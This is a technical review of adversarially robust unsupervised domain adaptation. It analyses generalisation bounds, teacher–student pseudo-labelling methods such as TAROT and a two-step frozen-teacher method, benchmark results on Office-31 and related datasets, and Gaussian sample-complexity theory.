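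The proof evaluates $f^*$ only at unperturbed inputs, so $\lambda_\rho$ contains no perturbation, whereas Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues use a joint loss on the worst perturbed target. The source loss is also clean, because the proof never perturbs source inputs. Only the target half of the discrepancy depends on $\varepsilon$.

### The running example

The 0–1 version of the bound is easiest to evaluate. Since source and target coincide in the running example, the discrepancy compares attacked and clean disagreement on the same inputs. The attack adds 1 at $x$ if $f$ and $f'$ agree there and the adversary can change the output of $f$, and otherwise adds nothing. The supremum is therefore attained at $f'=f$, so the discrepancy is the probability that the adversary can change the output of $f$.

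For the true threshold, this probability is 0.10. The source risk and the joint loss are both 0, so the bound is 0.10, which equals the robust risk. For $h_{0.53}$, the bound is $0.03+0.10=0.13$, although the robust risk is still 0.10. The bound counts the inputs between 0.50 and 0.53 twice, once as clean errors and once as inputs on which the adversary can change the output.

Shifting the target right by 0.03, so that its labels switch at 0.53, tests the bound under a real shift. For $h_{0.5}$, the source risk is 0, the discrepancy is 0.10 and the joint loss is 0.03. These sum to a bound of 0.13, while the true robust risk is 0.10. Enlarging the source budget gives a looser bound of 0.16, but calculating it requires only the size of a label-preserving shift, whereas calculating the joint loss requires target labels.

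A simpler robust bound is the clean bound of Zhang and colleagues plus the probability that the adversary can change the output on the target. In the shifted example, the clean discrepancy is 0.03, so this bound is $0.03+0.03+0.10=0.16$. The bound from a single supremum over the combined quantity is never larger than the bound from two separate terms, and here it is 0.03 smaller.

### The finite-sample theorem

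With $n$ labelled source inputs and $m$ unlabelled target inputs, Yang and colleagues state that, with probability at least $1-3\delta$, every $f$ in $F$ satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde R_T(f)\le{}& R^\rho_{\hat S}(f)+\tilde d^\rho_f(\hat S,\hat T)+\lambda_\rho+\frac{2\varepsilon L_f}{\rho}\\&+\frac{2C^2}{\rho}\mathfrak R_S(\Pi_1F)+\frac{2C}{\rho}\big[\mathfrak R_S(\Pi_HF)+\mathfrak R_T(\Pi_HF)\big]\\&+2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} .\end{aligned}$$

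The first two terms are the ramp loss on the source sample and the robust discrepancy between the two samples. The complexity terms involve two classes of real-valued functions. $\Pi_1F$ contains the functions that give a model's score for one fixed label. $\Pi_HF$ contains the functions $x\mapsto f_{h(x)}(x)$, which give one model's score for the label chosen by another. Neither class involves an adversary, so these terms are the same as in the clean bound.

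They are still large because the number of classes enters squared. Office-31, a collection of about 4,000 office photographs, has 31 classes. If the complexity of $\Pi_1F$ is $1/\sqrt n$ and $\rho=\log 4\approx1.39$, the term with $C^2$ falls to 0.1 only at about 190 million source images.

The remaining perturbation term contains the *local Lipschitz constant*

$$L_f=\sup_{x}\;\sup_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)}\frac{\|f(x')-f(x)\|_1}{\|x'-x\|_\infty},$$

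where $x$ ranges over all possible target inputs. It measures how fast the scores can change inside a perturbation ball. More data does not reduce it. It also brings the input dimension back into the bound. For a linear classifier with two labels, $L_f$ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The earlier classifier with 784 weights of 1/28 has $L_f=28$, so at $\varepsilon=8/255$ the term is $1.76/\rho$. It exceeds 1 unless the ramp is wider than 1.76.

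The local Lipschitz term replaces the adversarial Rademacher complexity that would ordinarily be needed to bound the robust disparity on the population by its value on the sample. In the proof, Yang and colleagues first remove the perturbation, which adds at most $2\varepsilon L_f/\rho$ to the bound. They then apply the sampling bound for the clean disparity and put the perturbation back on the sample, where it can only increase the disparity.

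The theorem's bound therefore includes the effect of the attack twice. After the first two steps, the sample disparity is still measured on clean inputs, and the Lipschitz term already accounts for the adversary. Stopping there would give a valid, smaller bound with no perturbation in the discrepancy. The robust discrepancy tightens the bound between populations, but it only loosens the finite-sample bound.

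In the running example, let the classifier have score $a(x-0.5)$ and set $\rho=1$. For slopes $a$ above 2.3, the clean ramp loss is $1/a$, the robust discrepancy is 0.10 and the Lipschitz term is $0.1a$. Even with unlimited data and a joint loss of 0, the smallest bound is 0.73, at a slope of about 3.2. Leaving the perturbation out of the discrepancy lowers it to 0.63. Part of the remaining 0.63 comes from an unnecessary factor of 2, since the margin changes by at most the ℓ1 change in the scores.

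The bound holds for all $f$ at once, including one chosen after seeing the data, because the Lipschitz step involves no sampling. But $L_f$ differs between classifiers, and its supremum over all target inputs cannot be determined from a finite sample. The swap of roles also matters here, because if the adversary had attacked $f'$, the term would have needed the largest Lipschitz constant in the whole class.

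For neural networks, the term is too large for the bound to give any information about the error rate. Yang and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constant by averaging over images from Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects shown in artwork, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. In one transfer, adversarial training reduced the estimate from about 6,650 to 1,015. With $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $\rho=\log4$, the lower value still gives a term of about 46, although the probability being bounded cannot exceed 1. The theorem uses a supremum, which would be at least as large as this average.

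### From the bound to TAROT

TAROT, short for Transferring Adversarially Robust Training, turns the terms of the theorem into losses for a neural network. The network has a feature extractor, a main head that predicts the final labels, and an auxiliary head that helps estimate the discrepancy. A separate teacher, adapted to the target without adversarial training, supplies pseudo-labels for the target inputs.

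In each training step, projected gradient descent perturbs the target inputs to make the network disagree with the teacher. Training then combines the following losses:

- The main head learns the true labels of clean source inputs.
- The auxiliary head learns to agree with the main head on clean source inputs and to disagree with it on perturbed target inputs. The feature extractor learns to prevent this, which brings the two domains closer together.
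- The main head learns the teacher's labels on the perturbed target inputs. Yang and colleagues use this adversarial training to keep the Lipschitz constant small.

The first two losses share a weight $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves only adversarial training on pseudo-labels, which is the main baseline in the experiments.

TAROT only approximates the discrepancy in the theorem. Its main head labels the clean target input and its auxiliary head receives the perturbed one, the same order that Zhang and colleagues use. To save computation, it reuses the perturbations found against the main head instead of searching for the worst point for the auxiliary head. It also replaces the ramp loss with cross-entropy, as the earlier work did, because the ramp loss gives vanishing gradients.

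An experiment on Office-Home supports using a clean loss on the source data. Replacing it with a robust loss lowered robust accuracy from 46.8% to 44.2%, about the same as with pseudo-labels alone (44.4%). Clean accuracy also fell slightly, and attacking the source inputs takes extra computation.

### Starting from a robust network

Yang and colleagues start from a feature extractor already adversarially trained on ImageNet with a small budget of 1/255. They argue that such a network has a small Lipschitz constant and hence a smaller bound. The effect in their experiments is very large. The table shows robust accuracy on Office-Home in per cent, averaged over the three transfers to ordinary photographs.

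| Budget | TAROT, robust start | TAROT, ordinary start | Pseudo-labels, robust start | Pseudo-labels, ordinary start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| 8/255 | 68.4 | 25.6 | 67.5 | 1.7 |
| 16/255 | 41.7 | 0.8 | 39.5 | 0.1 |

These results do not establish the Lipschitz explanation. At 16/255, TAROT without the robust start also has a clean accuracy of only 21%, and Yang and colleagues report that the training loss sometimes does not decrease at large perturbation budgets. A generalisation bound does not address this optimisation failure. Their published Lipschitz measurements compare training with and without attacks, but do not compare training from the two starting points.

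Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove what a classifier inherits from a robust representation $g$ if the new task trains only a linear head on top of it. For a fixed network and $n$ independent inputs, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$\text{robust loss}-\text{clean loss}\le C_1\|W\|\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/p)}{2n}} .$$

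$C_1$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, $C_2$ is its maximum, and $\|W\|$ is a norm of the head's weights, with the choice of norm depending on the loss. The average in the middle, which the paper calls *adversarial sensitivity*, can be computed without labels and is much less demanding than a supremum over all possible inputs. But the inequality does not hold for all networks at once, so a network trained on the target sample must be checked on fresh inputs.

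A second theorem gives a condition under which the predicted class of a single input cannot change. It requires that, for every competing class, the representation moves by less than the gap between the winning score and that class's score, divided by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. The condition is often stricter than necessary. With a representation learned from CIFAR-100 and a head for CIFAR-10, 42.2% of test images were still classified correctly under the attack, but only 13.4% met the condition.

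Neither theorem guarantees that the representation stays robust on new data. Nern and colleagues added linear heads to a network adversarially trained on ImageNet. The network's sensitivity was 1.3 on ImageNet, 2.8 on the Intel Image dataset, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Robust accuracy on the last three was 85%, 16% and 0%, although clean accuracy was at least 87% on each.

These theorems do not cover TAROT, because it updates the whole network. When Nern and colleagues also updated the whole network, sensitivity before the transfer no longer predicted robustness after it. Robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 0% to 63.5%, but for the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 it fell from 42.2% to 3.9%. TAROT keeps attacking the target inputs during training, which may preserve more of the initial robustness. The evidence for starting from a robust network is therefore mainly the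 accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured.

### Results on the target and on unseen domains

Yang and colleagues tested the final models with AutoAttack and averaged each result over three runs. The table compares TAROT with pseudo-labels alone and with SRoUDA, an earlier method that keeps improving its teacher during training. All three methods used the robust start. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the individual transfers.

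| Benchmark | Budget | SRoUDA | Pseudo-labels only | TAROT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31, 6 transfers | 16/255 | 75.5 / 44.2 | 88.0 / 83.0 | 89.3 / 83.3 |
| Office-Home, 12 transfers | 16/255 | 65.5 / 42.5 | 66.0 / 44.4 | 68.3 / 46.8 |
| VisDA2017, synthetic to real | 8/255 | 24.4 / 0.2 | 66.7 / 37.8 | 67.1 / 37.8 |
| DomainNet, 20 transfers | 4/255 | 29.6 / 19.1 | 28.5 / 19.6 | 35.7 / 22.2 |

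The published SRoUDA average on Office-Home, 57.97% clean and 33.42% robust accuracy, is a copy of the result for one transfer, from clip art to artwork. With the correct average, TAROT's lead in robust accuracy falls from 13.4 points to 4.3.

The advantage over pseudo-labels alone is clearest on DomainNet, the largest and hardest of the four collections. TAROT has the highest robust accuracy in all 20 transfers there, and its clean accuracy is seven points higher on average. On Office-31 and VisDA2017 the two methods are almost equally robust, and on Office-Home the advantage shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.6 when the budget falls to 8/255. The best $\alpha$ varies greatly between tasks, and a learner without target labels has no direct way to find it. On VisDA2017, robust accuracy on the target was highest at $\alpha=0$, which removes the source loss and the discrepancy.

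Yang and colleagues also claim that TAROT's robustness carries over to domains absent from training. In one comparison, with artwork as the source and photographs as the target, they report an average robust accuracy of 46.3% for TAROT, against 29.3% for pseudo-labels alone. That average includes the source domain, and only TAROT uses that domain's labels.

Over the 12 Office-Home transfers at 8/255, the average robust accuracy on the source is 68.4% for TAROT and 26.5% for pseudo-labels. On the two domains used by neither method, the averages are 25.8% and 22.4%. TAROT is better in 22 of these 24 comparisons, so its improvement on unseen domains is consistent but much smaller than the improvement in the published averages. The cause is unclear because $\alpha$ switches on the source labels and the discrepancy together, and labelled images from a second domain could improve robustness on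 unseen domains even without alignment.

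## Bounds that use a second model to label the target

TAROT trains a model on pseudo-labels from a teacher that was adapted to the target domain without adversarial training. TAROT's theorem does not include this teacher, but we can use the teacher to derive a much shorter bound, in which the perturbation affects one model and the domain shift affects the other.

### The teacher inequality

Let $g$ be any fixed function that labels inputs, and let

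$$\tilde R_T(f,g)=\Pr_{x\sim T}\,[\,\exists\, x'\in B_\varepsilon(x): f(x')\neq g(x)\,]$$

be the worst-case disagreement between a classifier $f$, the student, and the labels that the teacher $g$ gives to clean inputs. As in the first step of TAROT's proof, an error under attack means that $f(x')$ differs from $g(x)$ or that $g(x)$ is itself wrong. Hence

$$\tilde R_T(f)\;\le\;\tilde R_T(f,g)+R_T(g).$$

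Swapping the true label and $g(x)$ in the same argument gives $\tilde R_T(f,g)\le\tilde R_T(f)+R_T(g)$. The worst-case disagreement therefore differs from the robust risk by at most the teacher's clean error.

The first term is an ordinary robust risk on a single domain, with labels from the teacher $g$. Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate it, and the single-domain results apply if the teacher does not depend on the target sample. If the teacher was trained on the same inputs, the learner must either hold some out or bound the disagreement uniformly over all possible teachers, which brings back the complexity over pairs.

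The second term is a clean risk, so the bound of Ben-David and colleagues covers it, and only the teacher has to belong to $H$. This removes the obstacle to combining adaptation with improper learning, since the student can now be a majority vote outside the class. Suppose the learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri receives $n$ target inputs with the teacher's labels. If $R^*$ is the smallest robust target risk in $H$, some member of $H$ has a worst-case disagreement of at most $R^*+R_T(g)$ with the teacher. For $n\ge d_{VC}+\log(1/\delta)$, the vote therefore satisfies

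$$\tilde R_T(f)\le R^*+2R_T(g)+C\sqrt{\frac{d_{VC}+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a universal constant $C$.

Deng and colleagues concluded from their digit experiments that robustness is harder to transfer than accuracy. The teacher inequality shows that only the labels have to transfer, because the student can learn robustness on the target. Their SVHN network labelled 78.9% of clean SynthDigits images correctly but only 60.2% under attack. A student taught by that network would be guaranteed a lower robust error than its teacher once its worst-case disagreement with the teacher fell below 18.7%.

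The gap remains, however. The adversarially trained MNIST network has a clean error of 80.6% on SVHN, so using it as the teacher makes the bound useless, no matter how well the student imitates it.

### The running example with an imperfect teacher

With a perfect teacher, the true threshold has a worst-case disagreement of 0.10. The teacher's error is 0, so the bound equals the robust risk.

When the teacher is wrong on 5% of inputs, the bound depends on where those errors lie. The threshold $h_{0.55}$ is wrong between 0.50 and 0.55, where the adversary can already make the student output either label, so the disagreement stays at 0.10 and the bound is $0.10+0.05=0.15$. If the teacher is instead wrong between 0.90 and 0.95, the disagreement rises to 0.15 and the bound is $0.15+0.05=0.20$. The true robust risk is 0.10 in both cases.

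The second teacher gives a looser bound but does less harm. No threshold classifier can reproduce its isolated error near 0.9, so the students that agree best with it are still the thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55, which all have the lowest possible robust risk. With $h_{0.55}$ as the teacher, every threshold between 0.50 and 0.60 has the same disagreement of 0.10, so the student may end up at 0.60, where the robust risk is 0.15 and the bound is exact.

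For the target shifted by 0.03, with the source threshold $h_{0.5}$ as both teacher and student, the inequality gives $0.10+0.03=0.13$, the same as TAROT's population bound. Without target labels, the learner does not know the teacher's error of 0.03 and has to use the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which is 0.06 and raises the total to 0.16.

### Where earlier methods get target labels

The usual way to train on unlabelled inputs is self-training, which the review *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes as a loop of labelling the target inputs with a model and retraining the model on those labels. Many of the labels may be wrong, and *Domain Adaptation Using Pseudo Labels* (2024) warns that wrong labels can cause *confirmation bias*, in which a model trains on its own mistakes and so reinforces them. To limit this, *Pseudo-Labeling Curriculum for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*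 (2019) starts with target inputs whose labels are likely to be correct and adds the others as the classifier improves.

In the teacher inequality, confirmation bias means that the first term falls while the second rises, and the learner can measure only the first. In the extreme case of the target with reversed labels, the source threshold is wrong on every input, but a student that copies it has a measured disagreement of only 0.10.

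Methods for robust adaptation differ mainly in what they use in place of target labels. *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses no substitute. Its method, Robust Feature Adaptation (RFA), relies on networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. For each batch of images, RFA measures how similar the images are to one another in a robust network's features, and trains the new network to reproduce these similarities. It doesn't generate adversarial examples during adaptation.

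On Office-31, RFA raised robust accuracy from 1.7% to 74.3% at a perturbation budget of 3/255, while clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 84.2%. Starting from a robust network without the similarity loss gave 67.5% robust accuracy and 80.7% clean accuracy, so most of the improvement does not require that loss. The teacher inequality applies to labels, so it does not cover RFA, which uses similarities between images.

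*Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lo and Patel, 2022) uses the network's own output on the clean target image as the label. Its method, ARTUDA, searches for a perturbation that changes this output as much as possible, then trains the network to undo the change. The loss treats the clean output as a constant, so training moves the attacked output towards it. Since the teacher is the network itself, the inequality becomes $\tilde R_T(f)\le\tilde R_T(f,f)+R_T(f)$. A separate loss aligns the two domains to keep $R_T(f)$ small. On VisDA2017, ARTUDA reached 65.5% clean accuracy and 44.3% robust accuracy against a three-step attack, compared with 73.2% and 0.9% without a defence.

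SRoUDA and MIRoUDA both take pseudo-labels from a separate model trained beforehand. SRoUDA revises these labels, but MIRoUDA, which Yin, Zheng and Liu (2024) describe in *Towards Trustworthy Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, keeps them fixed because slight label noise may not harm adversarial training. MIRoUDA trains two student models in parallel on attacked target images and makes their features as independent of each other as possible, which should help against unfamiliar attacks. A further loss trains the students to agree with the model that supplied the labels on clean target images.

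MIRoUDA also penalises the squared length of the features of attacked images. Yin, Zheng and Liu justify this penalty as limiting the information the features carry about the input, assuming the features contain Gaussian noise of fixed size. Without such noise, the penalty need not constrain the classifier, because dividing the features by ten and multiplying the final layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty a hundred times smaller.

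### A frozen teacher

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, build a bound around a teacher that no longer changes. It covers the sum of the robust and clean risks:

$$\tilde R_T(h)+R_T(h)\le\tilde R_T(h,g)+R_T(h,g)+2R_T(g).$$

In their theorem, $g$ is the ideal target classifier, the member of $H$ with the lowest clean target risk. The result is the teacher inequality added to its clean counterpart. Neither half requires $g$ to be ideal, so the bound also holds for the imperfect teacher that their algorithm uses. (The printed proof subtracts class labels as if they were numbers, which does not give the 0–1 loss for more than two classes. The triangle inequality proves the result directly.)

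The clean disagreement $R_T(h,g)$ cannot exceed the worst-case disagreement, because every input lies in its own ball. A student that matches the teacher under attack therefore also matches it on clean inputs. The sum is also an unnecessarily indirect way to bound the robust risk. For the true threshold and the teacher $h_{0.55}$, it gives $0.10+0.05+0.10=0.25$, while the teacher inequality gives 0.15.

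Deng and colleagues bounded robust target risk in 2023, and Wang and colleagues did so in 2024. Huang and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first theory of robust unsupervised adaptation, and that earlier work proposed algorithms without theoretical guarantees. One of their own result tables includes the method of Wang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues, whose paper is also from 2025, begin their proof with the same triangle inequality. Huang and colleagues make a narrower contribution, an analysis that stops at the teacher and leaves the domain shift to whatever method trained it.

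Their algorithm is called DART, for Disentangled Adversarial Robustness Training. It is unrelated to the DART of Wang and colleagues, Divergence-Aware adveRsarial Training, which trains on source and target batches together and can renew its pseudo-labels at regular intervals. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues, called the two-step method below, works as follows:

1. An ordinary adaptation method trains a model on labelled source and unlabelled target inputs. This model becomes the teacher and does not change again.
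2. A student starts as a copy of the teacher and trains on target inputs only. One loss makes its output on attacked inputs match the teacher's output on the clean ones. Two others make its features and outputs match the teacher's on clean inputs. Inputs on which the teacher is unsure count less in the losses that compare outputs.

Freezing the teacher stops its errors from accumulating, but the student still learns from those that are already there.

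The theory requires the perturbation that maximises the student's loss. Huang and colleagues instead define the attack as maximising the loss of the adapted classifier, which is the teacher in the two-step method. A student can withstand these perturbations and still be vulnerable to ones chosen to maximise its own loss.

### Whether adversarial training and adaptation conflict

The argument for a frozen teacher starts from the case in which the model is its own teacher. The bound on the sum then becomes

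$$\tilde R_T(h)+R_T(h)\le\tilde R_T(h,h)+2R_T(h).$$

The first term is the probability that an attack can change the model's output, and the second is twice the model's clean error. Huang and colleagues argue that reducing one term may increase the other, because the clean output $h(x)$ appears in both. They call this an irreconcilable *entanglement* of adversarial training with adaptation, and use it to explain why adversarial training works poorly on an unlabelled target.

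The inequality does not imply such a conflict. In the running example, its right-hand side is smallest at the true threshold, where it equals 0.10, the correct value. A perfect frozen teacher gives the same threshold and value. A classifier that always outputs 1 reduces the first term to 0, but its clean error of 0.5 raises the bound to 1, so minimising the whole bound does not select it. If the classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart and $H$ is rich enough, a single classifier makes both terms zero.

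Any conflict must therefore come from training. The plausible mechanism is confirmation bias: if the model labels a clean target image wrongly, training it to give the attacked version the same label reinforces the error. The evidence is mixed on whether this explains the poor results of adversarial training.

Huang and colleagues compare two kinds of adversarial training. The first, AT, attacks source images using their true labels and aligns attacked target images with attacked source images. Only the second, based on TRADES, requires the model to give the same output for a target image before and after the attack. This constraint supposedly lowers clean accuracy, but AT lowered it more. On Office-31, with an adaptation method called MCC, clean accuracy fell from 89.7% to 67.8% with AT and to 76.4% with TRADES. With UPA, an adaptation method based on pseudo-labels, AT lowered clean accuracy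 by only 1.8 points and raised accuracy under attack from 14.3% to 74.9%.

Lo and Patel had already found a version of self-teaching that loses almost no clean accuracy. It aligns both clean and attacked target images with the source. Compared with no defence, it lowered clean accuracy on VisDA2017 from 73.2% to 73.0% and raised accuracy under a single-step attack from 21.2% to 39.4%. A fixed teacher is not enough to preserve clean accuracy, because when they instead used fixed pseudo-labels from an ordinary adapted model, clean accuracy fell to 33.1% and accuracy under attack was 27.1%.

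That fixed-teacher version never trained on clean target images, which may explain its failure. Huang and colleagues removed the clean-image losses from the two-step method and tested it on two Office-31 transfers. Average clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 66.4%, and accuracy under attack fell from 82.0% to 54.3%. The clean disagreement is redundant in the bound once the worst-case disagreement is small, but in training the student does not match the teacher perfectly under attack, and the clean losses evidently help.

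### Results of the two-step method

Huang and colleagues report results on five benchmarks: Office-31, Office-Home, VisDA2017, DomainNet and Amazon Reviews. Their abstract mentions only four. Their main attack is I-FGSM, which takes repeated gradient steps, like projected gradient descent. The stated perturbation budget is 0.1, with 40 steps.

The table gives average clean accuracy followed by accuracy under this attack, in per cent. The image results use MCC as the adaptation method, and the review results use PL-Mix, which relies on pseudo-labels.

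| Benchmark | No defence | AT | TRADES | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 89.7 / 34.2 | 67.8 / 55.9 | 76.4 / 58.9 | 89.0 / 88.1 |
| Office-Home | 71.4 / 35.5 | 55.8 / 48.5 | 61.4 / 55.2 | 70.0 / 69.2 |
| VisDA2017 | 83.7 / 42.5 | 64.0 / 48.9 | 69.8 / 56.2 | 80.1 / 74.8 |
| Amazon Reviews | 93.7 / 33.2 | 86.9 / 48.3 | – | 90.7 / 58.9 |

On DomainNet, with the adaptation method CDAN, the two-step method averages 29.9% clean accuracy and 26.9% accuracy under attack over 30 transfers, compared with 26.9% and 24.3% for TRADES. TRADES has higher accuracy under attack in three of the 30 tasks, although Huang and colleagues say that their method surpasses the others in all of them. One of the three results may be a misprint, because the two-step method has 53.9% clean accuracy but only 9.3% under attack in the transfer from clip art to real photographs.

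The near-perfect robustness on Office-31 and Office-Home is doubtful because the attack appears to be weak. For an undefended model adapted with CDAN from DSLR to webcam photographs in Office-31, Yin, Zheng and Liu report 0.5% accuracy under attack, while Huang and colleagues report 38.2%. An undefended model adapted with MDD kept 36.0% accuracy on average over Office-31 at a budget of 0.1, whereas Awais and colleagues measured 1.7% at 3/255. On the usual pixel scale, 0.1 is more than eight times as large as 3/255 and should leave the model with less accuracy.

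Some models are more accurate under attack than without it, although true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. For example, with CDAN and AT, transfer from DSLR photographs to Amazon product images gives 35.8% accuracy on clean images, 41.3% under I-FGSM and 47.9% under projected gradient descent.

Huang and colleagues also used AutoAttack, which is normally much stronger. On Office-31, accuracy under this attack was 84.9% for the two-step method with CDAN, 75.4% for SRoUDA, 56.5% for ARTUDA and 55.0% for RFA. But on Office-Home, from artwork to product images, the two-step method's accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (67.2%) than on clean images (66.2%), so these figures also need checking.

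The published Office-Home average for SRoUDA is the result for a single transfer, from clip art to artwork. TAROT's comparison contains the same mistake. The correct averages are 66.8% clean and 61.3% under AutoAttack, instead of 60.1% and 54.7%. The two-step method has 66.6% and 63.4%, so its lead under attack shrinks from 8.7 points to 2.1, and its clean accuracy is no longer higher. On VisDA2017, the two-step method's results with CDAN for the last six classes are identical to its results with MDD for the first six.

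The comparisons also do not all use the same attack. The main RFA figures for Office-31, 84.2% clean and 74.3% under attack, match those from Awais and colleagues' own evaluation.

The two-step method uses pseudo-labels to create attacks, which need a label to move away from, and to train the student. Huang and colleagues tested the first use, which is less important and had already appeared in *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks* (2021). When they created the training attacks with true labels instead, average accuracy under attack on Office-Home rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The student still learned from the teacher's outputs, so the experiment does not measure how much the teacher's errors harm the student.

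In another experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the teacher. The student's clean accuracy stayed close to the teacher's, and it reached 100% with a teacher trained on the true target labels. However, they tested the student on the same target images it was trained on, so this teacher had learned the test labels.

Testing on the training images also affects the main results, because the student was trained to resist attacks on those same images. Adversarially trained networks can be far less robust on new images, as the gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed. Estimating the first term of the teacher inequality requires attacking the student itself on target images that neither model saw during training.

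## Gaussian data: how many labelled and unlabelled examples robustness needs

Robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning for particular distributions, and the standard case is two overlapping Gaussians. Every error in this model has a formula, so we can count the labelled and unlabelled examples separately, and then consider unlabelled examples from another domain.

### Two Gaussian classes

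*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a model in which the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Given $y$, the input $x$ is Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $d$ coordinates. The vector $\mu$ has Euclidean length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1.

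For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is Gaussian with mean $\langle w,\mu\rangle$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. An ℓ∞ adversary lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The robust risk is therefore

$$\tilde R(w)=Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the clean risk.

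For example, when $d=784$, every coordinate of $\mu$ is 1, $\sigma=3.4$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the class means are 2 apart in each coordinate, and the adversary can move an input a quarter of that distance. The weights $w=\mu$ give a robust risk of $Q(4.12)$, or 0.002%. No classifier can do better, because an adversary who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate towards the other class leaves two Gaussians with means $\pm(1-\varepsilon)\mu$, and the lowest possible error in telling these apart is $Q(4.12)$.

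### One label for clean accuracy, about √d for robust accuracy

A learner who does not know $\mu$ can estimate it by averaging the $n$ labelled inputs, each multiplied by its label:

$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. With one label, each coordinate of $\hat w$ contains a signal of 1 and noise of typical size 3.4. The noise mostly cancels in the sum $\langle\hat w,\mu\rangle$, which stays close to $d$. The standard deviation of the margin is about $\sigma^2\sqrt d$, so the clean risk depends on the ratio $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is a small enough multiple of $d^{1/4}$, a single label gives a clean risk of at most 1% in any dimension.

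The same noise helps the adversary, because the ℓ1 norm adds up absolute values, so the noise does not cancel across coordinates. When noise dominates, $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1$ is about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$. This exceeds the signal $d$ until $n$ reaches about $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$.

The table evaluates the formula for the numerical case, with the random sums replaced by their typical values.

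| Labelled examples | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 55% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 11% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 1.3% |
| 20 | below 0.001% | 0.11% |
| unlimited | below 0.001% | 0.002% |

With one labelled example, the classifier is right on 99% of clean inputs, but its robust risk is above 50%, which is the robust risk of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Reducing the robust risk to 1% takes 11 labelled examples, which roughly agrees with $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d=7$.

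Schmidt and colleagues prove that order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ labels are enough for a robust risk of 1% when $\varepsilon\le1/4$. For budgets below $d^{-1/4}/4$, which is 0.047 at $d=784$, one label is enough. Their main theorem is a lower bound for every learning algorithm, linear or not. If $\mu$ is itself random with standard normal coordinates, and

$$n\le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

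for a certain constant $c$, the expected robust risk is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. The best that any learner can then do is hardly better than a constant answer.

The proof uses the distribution of $\mu$ given the sample. Under this distribution, a new input with label $+1$ is Gaussian around some vector $\bar z$, and one with label $-1$ is Gaussian around $-\bar z$. If the adversary subtracts $\bar z$ from the first kind and adds it to the second, both have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time. The adversary can do this if no coordinate of $\bar z$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. Each coordinate has standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$, and the largest of the $d$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that, which explains the logarithm in the bound.

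The theorem is uninformative at the size of a small image. In 784 dimensions the largest coordinate is typically 3.3 standard deviations, which is 0.94 for $n=1$ and $\sigma=3.4$, well above the budget of 0.5. With the explicit constants in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), $\sigma=d^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the lower bound applies to a sample of one example only from about 145,000 dimensions. The table therefore shows that averaging fails with one label, but not that every method must fail.

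The attack in the proof adds one fixed vector to each class and does not depend on the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the lower bound therefore also holds for a worst-case distribution shift with no adversary. The shift moves each labelled input by at most $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, so the target distribution lies within the perturbation ball of the source.

These results are consistent with the worst-case result of Hanneke and Shaeiri. Their bound is informative only when the number of examples exceeds the VC dimension, which is 784 for linear classifiers without an offset. The Gaussian gap appears at much smaller sample sizes, between 1 and a multiple of 28.

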